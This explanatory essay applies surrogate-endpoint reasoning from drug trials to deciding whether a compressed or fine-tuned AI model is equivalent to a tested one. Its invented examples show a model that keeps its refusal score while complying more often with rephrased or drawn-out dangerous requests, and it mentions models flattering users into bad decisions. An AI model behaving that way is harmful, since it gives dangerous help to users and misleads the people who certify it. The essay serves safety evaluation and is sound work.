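# When preserving measured properties preserves what matters, from surrogate endpoints to model equivalence

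## What surrogates are, and what it means to call two models equivalent

A surrogate is a measurement used in place of an outcome people care about, usually because the outcome is slow, rare or expensive to observe. For example, regulators judge many drugs by their effect on blood pressure or tumour size, when patients want to live longer or feel better. AI developers also use surrogates when they judge a model by its test scores instead of by what it does once people are using it.

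Developers rely on surrogates most when they change a model they have already assessed. Suppose a company has spent two months testing a language model before release. It ran standard exams in mathematics and coding, checked that the model refuses a set of dangerous requests, and paid outside specialists to spend several weeks trying to get harmful help out of it. The model is costly to run, so engineers compress it to a quarter of its size. They rerun the exams and the refusal set in an afternoon, and every score is within half a point of the original. The company now has to decide whether to repeat the specialist testing or apply the old results to the compressed model.

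Continuing to rely on the old results means calling the two models equivalent based on their scores. That may well be reasonable, depending on how the scores relate to everything nobody retested.

### Blood pressure and stroke

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". The valued outcome is whatever the surrogate stands in for, which is one of those three things in medicine and the model's conduct and effects in use for an AI model.

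Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate, and stroke is the outcome that matters. Few people in a trial will have a stroke in any one year, so a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of patients and several years, while a drug's effect on blood pressure shows within weeks. In *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the FDA therefore accepts a fall in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) in place of a reduction in strokes. By its own count, the agency relied on a surrogate for 45 percent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012.

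The case for blood pressure comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that apart from luck the groups differ only in the treatment they get. Such a trial estimates a treatment effect. Training material from ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, describes this as a comparison of the outcomes that the same patients would have under each treatment. Since no patient can experience both outcomes, the trial compares randomised groups instead. A blood pressure trial can estimate a treatment's effects on both blood pressure and strokes. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021) pooled 48 such trials with 344,716 participants in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, and found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut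 the risk of stroke by 13%. For major cardiovascular events as a whole, larger falls in pressure brought proportionally larger benefits.

### Why a correlate need not be a surrogate

People with grey hair have fewer years left to live, on average, than people without it, because age both turns hair grey and raises the risk of death. Hair colour is therefore a decent predictor of death, but dyeing it doesn't increase life expectancy.

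High blood pressure is also associated with stroke, but that alone would not have made it a surrogate. The review *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* notes that observational studies can show that people with high blood pressure are at greater risk, but not that lowering the pressure removes the risk. Showing that required trials in which blood pressure was lowered.

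A paper on cancer trials, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, gives three mechanisms that can separate a marker from the outcome it predicts. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the marker. Some other feature of the patient may drive both marker and outcome, as age both turns hair grey and raises the risk of death. Or doctors may see the marker and change the patient's other treatment in response. According to the paper, patients with better values of a candidate surrogate usually do better, but it is less common for treatments that improve the surrogate more to also improve the outcome more. Only this treatment-level relation helps anyone choose a treatment, and often nobody has checked it. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites a review of 37 surrogate markers used for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published meta-analysis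 relating effects on the marker to effects on patients for 22 of them, and only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

The same problem could arise with AI models. Suppose that models on the market with higher exam scores are also better at refusing dangerous requests, but only because richer companies spend more on both. A developer who then trained a model on exam questions would raise its score without improving its refusals, and might make them worse.

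### Three ways to change a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the probability of each possible next word, given the text so far. Developers change these weights after the main training for many reasons. Three methods account for much of this change, and each is meant to preserve something different.

Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A weight that took up 16 bits, enough for about 65,000 distinct values, might be cut to 4 bits, enough for only 16 values. If the available values lie 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. That shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35. The compressed model is meant to respond to every input as the original would, apart from rounding error that the engineers hope is too small to matter.

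In distillation, developers train a second model (the student), usually a smaller one, to imitate the first (the teacher). The student is trained either to reproduce the teacher's next-word probabilities or on text the teacher generated. The two models need not share any weights. The method aims to preserve the teacher's responses on the training prompts, and developers hope the resemblance extends to other prompts.

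Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's past letters to patients. The developer wants some behaviour to change and the rest to stay the same, so "the scores are unchanged" should be true of only some of the model's scores. Unless the developer mixes in examples of the old behaviour or penalises drift away from it, little in the procedure protects the behaviour that should stay the same, apart from the training being short.

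### The inference in symbols

Three letters are enough to state the problem.

- Z is the version in use. Z = 0 is the reference model, the one already assessed, and Z = 1 is the modified model. In a drug trial, Z is the treatment.
- S is the measured set, meaning all the properties that someone checks on both versions. For the company above, S is the exam scores and the refusal rate.
- T is the valued outcome.

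ΔS is the effect on S of switching Z from 0 to 1, and ΔT is the effect on T. The company knows that ΔS is about zero (in practice, smaller than a margin it should have fixed beforehand) and wants to conclude that ΔT is about zero too.

Engineers can give the same prompt to both versions of a model and compare the responses directly, so they don't need randomised groups to measure ΔS, as they would with patients. This mostly doesn't work for T, because a user has a given conversation once, with one version, and acts on the answer once. To measure ΔT in use, a developer would have to randomly assign users to versions and wait for the outcomes, much as a drug company does.

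### Moving a surrogate and holding it still

People use surrogates for two purposes, and evidence that supports one may offer little support for the other. A drug company wants to change the surrogate, and predicts fewer strokes because its new drug lowers blood pressure. The developer with the compressed model wants the surrogate to stay the same, and infers from the absence of change that nothing else changed.

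A rough equation shows why this matters:

ΔT = b · ΔS + d

Here b is the change in T per unit change in S, and d is the switch's effect on T that does not go through S. Real effects may not be linear, but the argument does not depend on linearity.

For the drug company, the first term does the work. If a drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg, the estimate from Adler and colleagues implies roughly a 24% lower risk of stroke, and a side route worth a few percent in the wrong direction would not spoil the prediction. For the developer, ΔS is zero, so the first term vanishes whatever b is, and ΔT = d. A developer could have superb evidence that models with higher refusal scores do less harm in use, and it would be evidence about b. The question was about d. (Statisticians have a stricter version of the demand that d be zero, the surrogacy condition: to someone who already knows S, learning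 Z adds nothing about T.)

A large trial shows that d can matter even for blood pressure. The American College of Cardiology's *Losartan Intervention For Endpoint reduction in hypertension (LIFE) study* (2013) summarises a comparison of losartan and atenolol in 9,193 patients with high blood pressure and thickened heart muscle. Doctors adjusted the doses in both groups towards the same target. Pressure fell by 30.2/16.6 mm Hg on losartan and 29.1/16.8 on atenolol, so S was nearly the same in both groups. Yet 5% of the losartan patients had a stroke, against 7% of the atenolol patients, a reduction in risk of about a quarter. At the rate that Adler and colleagues found, the extra 1.1 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure would explain a reduction of about 3%. *Stroke reduction in hypertensive adults with cardiac hypertrophy*, a later reanalysis of the trial by Kizer, Dahlof and colleagues, found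 that the benefit was independent of blood pressure, including its changes during the study.

One trial is limited evidence, and its patients were at high risk. Three earlier trials comparing other drug classes with beta-blockers (atenolol's class) and diuretics found no difference in efficacy. The FDA's *Hypertension Indication* (2011), a guidance document on drug labels, reports no consistent differences between classes in survival, heart attack or stroke among regimens with the same pressure goals, but notes that some may exist. So groups with equal blood pressure have usually had similar rates of stroke. But anyone who had certified losartan and atenolol as interchangeable for these high-risk patients because they had the same effect on blood pressure would have been wrong about stroke, the outcome for which blood pressure is the best-supported surrogate.

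The scatter of past changes around the line that b describes does bear on d. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, measured this scatter across 18 trials of drugs against placebo or no treatment. Differences in systolic pressure accounted for about 41% of the variation in stroke reduction between trials. A new drug would have to lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mm Hg more than the comparison before the earlier trials would support a confident prediction of any benefit. With a smaller difference, those trials can't rule out that the drug does nothing for strokes or makes them more likely. Some of the scatter must be chance, since the smaller trials had few strokes. Even so, the literature treats blood pressure as close to a gold standard among surrogates, and it supports predictions about large changes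 much better than conclusions from no change.

Drug regulators sometimes accept the second kind of inference. When a manufacturer changes how it makes a biological drug, ICH allows it to compare measured attributes of the product before and after the change. The FDA's text of the guideline, *Guidance for Industry*, requires that the attributes be "highly similar" and that existing knowledge be good enough to predict that any remaining differences will not harm safety or efficacy. The developer in the example has met only the first of these requirements.

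### Which outcomes a certificate covers

This section has so far treated T as a single thing, which is a simplification even in medicine. Lassere and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same trials with deaths in place of strokes, and could not estimate a threshold for cardiovascular deaths or for deaths from all causes. In the pooled data of Adler and colleagues, a 5 mm Hg reduction lowered the risk of stroke by 13% but of cardiovascular death by only 5%. In the losartan trial, 6% of patients on losartan developed diabetes, against 8% on atenolol, a difference that few people would think to predict from blood pressure.

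Drug labels deal with this by naming outcomes. In 2011 the FDA recommended wording that credits lower blood pressure with preventing cardiovascular events, "primarily strokes and myocardial infarctions" (heart attacks). The guidance treats effects on heart failure or diabetic kidney disease as properties of particular drugs, and as good reasons to choose one over another. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* makes the general point that a surrogate is useful only once someone has specified the clinical endpoint, the type of treatment and the population. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, also warn that trials built around surrogates tend to be small and short, and so give little information about harms. Quickly rerunning benchmarks on a model gives little information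 about harms for the same reason.

Medicine can judge treatments by how patients feel, function and survive, but there is no agreed list of outcomes for a language model. The list might include giving true answers, refusing to help with weapons, keeping private data private, working as well in Swahili as in English, staying steady over a conversation of several hours, and not flattering people into bad decisions. If T means "everything we value", no finite set S of measurements is enough, because someone can always name an outcome that nothing in S bears on. A certificate of equivalence can therefore be checked only if it specifies which outcomes it covers.

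An honest certificate for the compressed model might state that exam scores and refusals stayed within half a point after quantization to 4 bits. It might add that, based on experience with similar compressions, the model can be expected to match the original's accuracy on ordinary coding questions and its refusal of plainly worded dangerous requests in English. That expectation is justified only if such experience exists. The certificate would not cover resistance to a skilled person who spends days trying to get around the refusals, which the company paid the specialists to test.

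## When no change in the measurements implies no change in the outcome

A certificate of equivalence can specify the outcomes it covers and still be wrong about them. Matching scores support the certificate only if no change in the measurements (S) implies no change in the outcome (T). In the 1980s, a biostatistician worked out the conditions under which this inference is valid in drug trials.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, responded to papers that defined a surrogate mainly by its statistical relationship with the outcome. He proposed a stricter definition, under which S is a surrogate for T if a valid test of whether treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether treatment affects T. Someone who looks only at S should then get the right answer about whether the treatment affects T. Prentice considered also requiring information about the size of the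 effect, but thought a definition based only on whether there is an effect would be much easier to apply.

The definition refers to particular treatments, so a measurement can be a surrogate for T only with respect to those treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs for hypertension, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

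### The two premises

Suppose S takes one of a few values s, such as "pass" and "fail". The probability of a good outcome with version Z is then

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z), summed over the values of s.

In words, take the chance of a good outcome given each test result, weight it by how often that result occurs, and add up. This is true of any S, T and Z. The version Z appears in only two places on the right, so if neither of those changes, the left side can't change. That gives an argument with two premises:

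1. S has the same distribution in both versions: P(S | Z = 1) = P(S | Z = 0).
2. Given S, T has the same distribution in both versions: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

If both hold, T has the same distribution in both versions. The second premise is the surrogacy condition, the core of Prentice's criteria. Prentice wrote it for survival times, with the death rate at each moment in place of P(T) and the surrogate's history up to that moment in place of S. In *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (1992), Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin restated it for yes-or-no outcomes, which is the form used here.

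Rerunning the old tests gives evidence only about premise 1. Matching scores may not be enough to establish even that premise, because when S has several parts, the premise is about their joint distribution. Suppose the reference model and the modified model each refuse 90% of a list of dangerous requests in English and 90% of the same list in Swahili. The reference model fails on the same requests in both languages, while the modified model's failures in the two languages don't overlap. A user who tries both languages therefore gets harmful help with 10% of the list from the reference model and 20% from the modified model.

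Prentice added two further conditions. S must be associated with T, so that P(T | S) differs from P(T), and the treatment's effects on S must not cancel out in T. Inferring a change in T from a change in S requires these conditions. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an artificial dataset in which the effects cancel. S has three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the event T, whichever treatment they received. One treatment puts 10%, 60% and 30% of patients at those levels, and the other puts 30%, 20% and 50% there. The treatments differ in their effect on S, and premise 2 holds exactly, yet 56% of patients have the event under both.

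The surrogacy condition guarantees that a treatment with an effect on T also has an effect on S, but it does not guarantee the converse, as *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out. The developer needs the guaranteed direction, which implies that a treatment with no effect on S has none on T.

Whatever S is, the developer needs a reason to believe premise 2. If S were the number of letters in the model's name, compression would leave it unchanged, so premise 1 would hold. But the name has no bearing on conduct, so premise 2 would reduce to P(T | Z) = P(T), which is the conclusion the developer was trying to reach. A better S makes premise 2 easier to believe because it captures more of the ways the two versions could differ.

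### A refusal score that stays at 90%

An invented example shows how much can go wrong when premise 2 fails. Each case is a dangerous request. In the test, the model receives the request once, in plain words, and S is whether it refuses. T is whether the model behaves safely when real users make the same request in their own way, perhaps over a long conversation.

| Result on the refusal test | Share of cases, both versions | Safe in use, reference model | Safe in use, modified model |
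|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| Fail | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 92.2% | 76% |

The reference model behaves safely in 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2% of cases, and the modified model in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. Unsafe conduct has roughly tripled, from 7.8% of cases to 24%, while the score has stayed at 90%. Compression could cause this by weakening the response to rephrased requests while leaving the response to plain wording intact.

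In the rough equation ΔT = b · ΔS + d, the whole loss is d, which here is 0.9 × (80% − 98%), or −16.2 percentage points.

Premise 2 requires a pass to mean the same thing in both versions, which can only be checked by comparing them. A larger refusal test would not help. Using 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would only confirm more precisely that both versions pass 90% of the time, which was not in doubt. Confirming that the test still predicts conduct in the modified model would not help either. Cases that pass are twice as likely to be safe as cases that fail, so the test does predict conduct there, but this result covers only one version.

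The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. If the developer can tolerate a loss of one percentage point in T, safety among the passing cases can fall by about 1.1 points, provided nothing else changes. But the developer needs evidence that the fall is no larger than that, and the refusal score doesn't provide it.

### A separate premise for each outcome

Suppose the certificate also covers coding, and both versions write working code in 85% of sessions whatever their results on the refusal test. Premise 2 holds for this outcome, so the same measurements on the same two models support a correct conclusion about code, even though the conclusion they support about dangerous requests is badly wrong. If the certificate lists outcomes T₁, T₂ and T₃, the argument for each shares only premise 1. The developer needs a separate version of premise 2 for each outcome, P(T₁ | S, Z) = P(T₁ | S) and so on,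 and evidence for one version may be no evidence for the others.

Premise 2 can be hard to satisfy even for a single outcome. Colleagues of Prentice were studying whether mammography trials could count diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer instead of deaths from breast cancer, and Prentice worked out what the premise would require. Screening must make no difference to the risk of dying of breast cancer among women without an advanced diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening must also make no difference to that risk among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough that these women face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

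His remedy in such cases was to add more information to S. Doctors who record only whether a tumour has disappeared will miss the effect of a treatment that often shrinks tumours without removing them, and adding a category for partial response would fix that. The developer could similarly test each request in plain words, then rephrased, then after ten turns of conversation. In the invented example, the modified model would probably do worse on the rephrased requests. The difference between the versions would then violate premise 1, which the developer checks, rather than premise 2, which the developer assumes. However, more measurements would have to match before anyone could call the models equivalent.

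No list of categories covers every way a treatment can affect survival, though. Prentice noted that treatments can also do so without acting through the tumour, for example if one of them is toxic enough to kill patients.

### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

When a trial has recorded both S and T, researchers can test premise 2 by regression. They estimate the effect of treatment on T with and without adjusting for S. If S captures the treatment's whole effect on T, the adjusted effect should be zero.

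But a small trial will often fail to find an adjusted effect whether or not there is one. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease in which people gradually lose their sight. S was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and T was losing at least three by one year. The drug turned out to do harm, multiplying the odds of T by 1.93. After adjustment for S, the odds ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant. A lenient reader would say that S had passed, even though a good part of the estimated effect remained.

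Freedman and colleagues proposed reporting the proportion of the treatment effect that S explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

They suggested accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of the effect it explained exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. Their own example was a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. Heart attacks or deaths from coronary disease occurred in 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group. On the log-odds scale, the effect was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol at one year and −0.131 after, so cholesterol explained about half of it. The confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Values above 1 are possible because adjustment can reverse the sign of the effect. For the eye trial, the estimate was 0.45, with an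 interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

The intervals are so wide because the formula divides by the effect on T, which most trials measure poorly. Freedman and colleagues calculated how often a surrogate that explains the whole effect would be shown to explain at least half of it. When the effect on T is twice its standard error, roughly what a trial needs for a significant result, the chance is at best 39% in the scenarios they considered. When the effect is four times its standard error, the chance reaches 92%, but showing that the surrogate explains three quarters remains unlikely. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the eye trial's interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75, narrow enough to conclude that S was incomplete. But as Buyse and Molenberghs observe, researchers who could measure the effect on T precisely would have little need for a surrogate.

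The formula suits a developer even less. A modification that works as intended has no effect on T, so the denominator of the proportion explained is zero. It is better to estimate the adjusted effect itself, with an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial reports, calls the Prentice criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) treats it as settled that researchers must check across many trials, not just one, whether effects on S predict effects on T (trial-level surrogacy).

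### Common causes

The regression has a second problem, which more data would not fix. Researchers randomize the treatment but not S. A patient's S depends partly on the treatment and partly on traits the patient already had, some of which also affect T. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same S can therefore mean comparing people who differed before treatment.

Here is an invented trial with three equally large groups of patients, from healthiest to sickest.

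| Group | Blood pressure without the drug | Blood pressure with the drug | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | 90% | 95% |
| B | High | Low | 70% | 85% |
| C | High | High | 50% | 60% |

The researchers can't see these groups. Among patients with low pressure, 90% survive in both arms, although the untreated patients are all from group A and the treated patients are a mixture of A and B. Among patients with high pressure, 60% survive in both arms. The adjusted effect of the drug is therefore exactly zero, and the proportion explained is 100%. Yet the drug improves survival in groups A and C, where it doesn't change blood pressure. The regression doesn't detect this benefit because treatment moves the sicker patients of group B into the low-pressure category, where they lower the average survival rate.

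This example doesn't refute the two-premise argument, which is only arithmetic, and premise 2 is true for this drug, but only by coincidence. If the same patients took a second drug that had the side benefit but no effect on blood pressure, survival would rise while S stayed the same. Anyone who relied on the first trial would wrongly conclude that the second drug did nothing. If the side effect were harmful, they could miss the harm in the same way.

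Common causes can also produce a false alarm. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, describe a hypothetical model of drugs for irregular heartbeat in which treatment affects the outcome only by way of S, and an unmeasured trait affects both S and the outcome. Their probabilities imply that, among patients with the worse value of S, 97% of the untreated have a good outcome and only 10% of the treated. A regression would report an enormous side effect where there is none. (The same model produces the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves S, S improves the outcome, and the treatment makes the outcome worse.)

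### Sorting patients by both possible results

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification as a way round the problem of common causes. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it. Frangakis and Rubin grouped patients by this pair of values, as the table above does with groups A, B and C. Treatment can't move anyone from one group to another, because the pair describes what would happen under either assignment. Comparing treated with untreated patients within a group is therefore still a fair randomised comparison.

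They used these groups to state the requirement that treatment can affect T only if it has affected S. Weir and Taylor (2022) summarise this requirement in *Informed decision‐making* under its usual name, causal necessity. Groups A and C in the invented trial violate it, although the regression did not reveal a problem.

Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, made this something researchers could estimate. They define a surface that gives the treatment's effect on disease risk for every pair of values S(1) and S(0). Average causal necessity means that the surface is zero wherever S(1) = S(0). They add average causal sufficiency, which means that any change in S beyond some fixed size comes with a change in risk. A company with a new vaccine wants both properties, but the developer with the compressed model needs only the first.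 The relevant quantity for the developer is what Gilbert and Hudgens call the expected dissociative effect, the average effect on the outcome among people whose S does not change. If S is unchanged in every case, that average equals ΔT.

Causal necessity makes the first premise more demanding because S itself must stay the same in every single case, whereas Prentice's condition required only that the distribution of S stay the same. Two models that each pass 90% of a test may pass different items, and causal necessity does not guarantee the same outcome on the items where they differ.

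Both conditions also concern averages over groups. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that meets Prentice's condition exactly, where the treatment makes no one's S worse and a better S never harms anyone. The treatment still leaves 23.5% of individuals worse off, although it raises the overall rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. A second example shows the same problem for principal surrogates. A certificate about average behavior can therefore be correct while many users get worse results than before. If harm to individual users matters, the certificate has to list it as an outcome.

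Principal stratification is hard to apply because nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) in one patient. In the HIV vaccine trials that Gilbert and Hudgens considered, S(0) is effectively known, because almost no one given a placebo develops an immune response specific to HIV. They still had to estimate how strongly each placebo recipient would have responded to the vaccine, using a measurement taken before the trial. This required them to assume that the measurement was related to infection only through the immune response it predicted.

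In *Principal Stratification* (2011), Pearl objects to the definition itself, arguing that it describes only what happened in the original study, whereas people want a surrogate for later studies in which they will measure S but not T. He reports that he and Elias Bareinboim constructed one variable that passes the test for a principal surrogate but is useless for prediction under new conditions, and another that predicts effects reliably but fails the test.

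A surrogate can satisfy causal necessity and still predict poorly. Suppose a drug works only in people with a certain enzyme and also turns those people's urine blue. Blue urine passes, since no one benefits without it, but it would be a poor guide to the next drug, which might contain a dye. A surrogate that fails the test can still be useful for prediction. Suppose every drug of some type adds two points of benefit on top of whatever it achieves through S. S then fails causal necessity, but anyone who knows about the two points can still use it to predict accurately.

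In *External Validity and Transportability*, Pearl and Bareinboim build the change of conditions into the definition of a surrogate. They call S a surrogate if measuring it in the new setting lets researchers carry over the effect on T without measuring T again, whatever caused S to vary there. This seems the right requirement, but it is hard to meet because it takes knowledge of how S and T come about, which no set of matching scores can provide.

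### Running both versions on the same input

An engineer can record both S(0) and S(1) with two versions of a model, unlike with two treatments for a patient. The engineer can therefore observe the principal strata directly, without Gilbert and Hudgens's assumptions about missing values.

That makes causal necessity testable for some outcomes. A specialist could press both versions on 200 dangerous requests that both refuse when asked plainly. If the figures in the 90% example apply to these requests, the specialist would get harmful help from the reference model on about 4 and from the modified model on about 40. This would reveal a difference that no amount of refusal testing could, with a small fraction of the original specialist work. The modified model's 80% in that example could mean that it behaves worse on the same requests or that it passes a different, more difficult set. Pairing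 the versions on requests that both pass distinguishes these explanations.

The pairing is imperfect. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same version can refuse a request once and comply the next time. The developer therefore has to run each version several times and compare the difference between versions with the difference between repeated runs of the same version. In a conversation, the two versions stop receiving the same input once their replies differ. A specialist who finds a way past one version will also try it on the other, so the developer should randomize the order in which specialists test them.

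A paired test also covers only the requests in the sample and the outcomes someone can score from the model's output. Finding out whether months of flattery from the model lead people into bad decisions would still take a randomised trial of users.

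## How surrogate endpoints have failed in medicine

Trials that measure survival are slow and expensive, so researchers are tempted to skip them when a surrogate looks convincing. In the 1980s, cardiologists had a very convincing surrogate in premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Many people have these beats after a heart attack, often without feeling them. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that researchers had linked an increase in these beats to a fourfold higher death rate.

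### Why suppressing extra beats seemed safe

Between 8 and 15 percent of people who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm failed, and an extra beat at the wrong moment was a plausible trigger. Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so they were more than a sign of a weak heart. Doctors could suppress them very effectively with drugs, notably encainide and flecainide.

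There was some evidence against the surrogate. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, several earlier trials had tested whether drugs against irregular rhythms save lives after a heart attack. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and they do much besides steadying the rhythm. The other drugs had shown no significant benefit, and some had not even shown a favourable trend. But the entry also gives reasons to discount these results. Most of the studies were small, they had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and they may have used the wrong drugs or doses. These criticisms were reasonable, and together they allowed people to keep believing in the surrogate.

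The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for serious arrhythmias, but doctors also prescribed them for mild ones. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with 500 patients. It confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats, but it was too small to show whether the drugs affected deaths. The full trial began in June 1987 and aimed to recruit 4,400 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

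Every patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug that had worked or switch to a placebo. So the trial tested the drugs only on people in whom they had already reduced the surrogate endpoint, extra heartbeats.

The investigators were confident enough to plan a one-sided test, designed to detect only benefit. The trial's independent monitoring board demanded stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, which it did not expect to need.

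In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y". One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. The board chose not to find out which group was which, because these were only about 5% of the deaths it expected by the end of the trial. The gap widened, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking one of the drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

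DeMets and Friedman also give the final counts, which include seven patients on the drugs and one on placebo whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest.

| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs that suppressed arrhythmias nearly tripled deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia. The reason was still unclear when the trial ended. Maloney suggests that such drugs can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more prone to one when its blood supply falls.

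The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks. Anyone comparing the drugs with placebo on these events alone would have called them equivalent.

The trial continued with moricizine, and the investigators fixed a weakness in the design. In the original trial, every patient had taken an active drug before randomisation, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. The new version gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. In that time, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped that part of the trial as well.

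Some later papers, including the one by Yin and colleagues, repeat a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. The trial alone doesn't support a figure that high. If all 200,000 people taking either drug had faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, about 9,400 more of them would have died in ten months, though many of those people were taking the drugs for other conditions. At that rate, 50,000 deaths would take years. The trial does show that a widespread practice was killing some of the patients it was meant to protect.

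The result can also be applied too broadly. The investigators said they did not know whether it applied to patients other than those they had studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later applied it to many heart conditions for which there was no direct evidence.

### Better cholesterol and more deaths

One lesson from the arrhythmia trial is that a correlation alone doesn't justify trusting a surrogate. The case for torcetrapib, a drug that Barter and colleagues tested in the 2000s, rested on more than a correlation.

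LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, while HDL cholesterol is associated with lower risk. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. *Obicetrapib*, a review of this family of drugs, describes why blocking CETP looked promising. People born without working CETP had very high HDL and, it seemed, less coronary disease. Animals without the CETP gene developed clogged arteries more slowly, and animals given it developed them faster. People with common gene variants that weaken CETP had fewer heart attacks and deaths. The genetic evidence is especially persuasive because people don't choose their genes, so it avoids many of the common causes that make ordinary correlations misleading.

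*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial that gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin (a standard cholesterol drug) or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%, both large changes in the desired direction. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*. They stopped after a median of 550 days. The absolute increase in harm was smaller than in the arrhythmia trial. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports increases of 1.2 percentage points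 for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The rise in blood pressure can't explain most of the additional deaths. In the trials pooled by Adler and colleagues, a fall of 5 mm Hg cut cardiovascular deaths by about 5%, so a similar rise should increase them by roughly as much, and the increase with torcetrapib was many times larger. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) also reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die, though this evidence is weaker because patients were not randomly assigned to larger or smaller rises.

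*Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the deaths to side effects unrelated to CETP. Barter and colleagues found evidence of such side effects but could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Their more cautious reading of the trial seems right. Either way, the warning signs were in measurements that nobody was using as the surrogate. Someone who checked a wide set of measurements for any change would have had good reason to worry, even though the cholesterol results looked very good.

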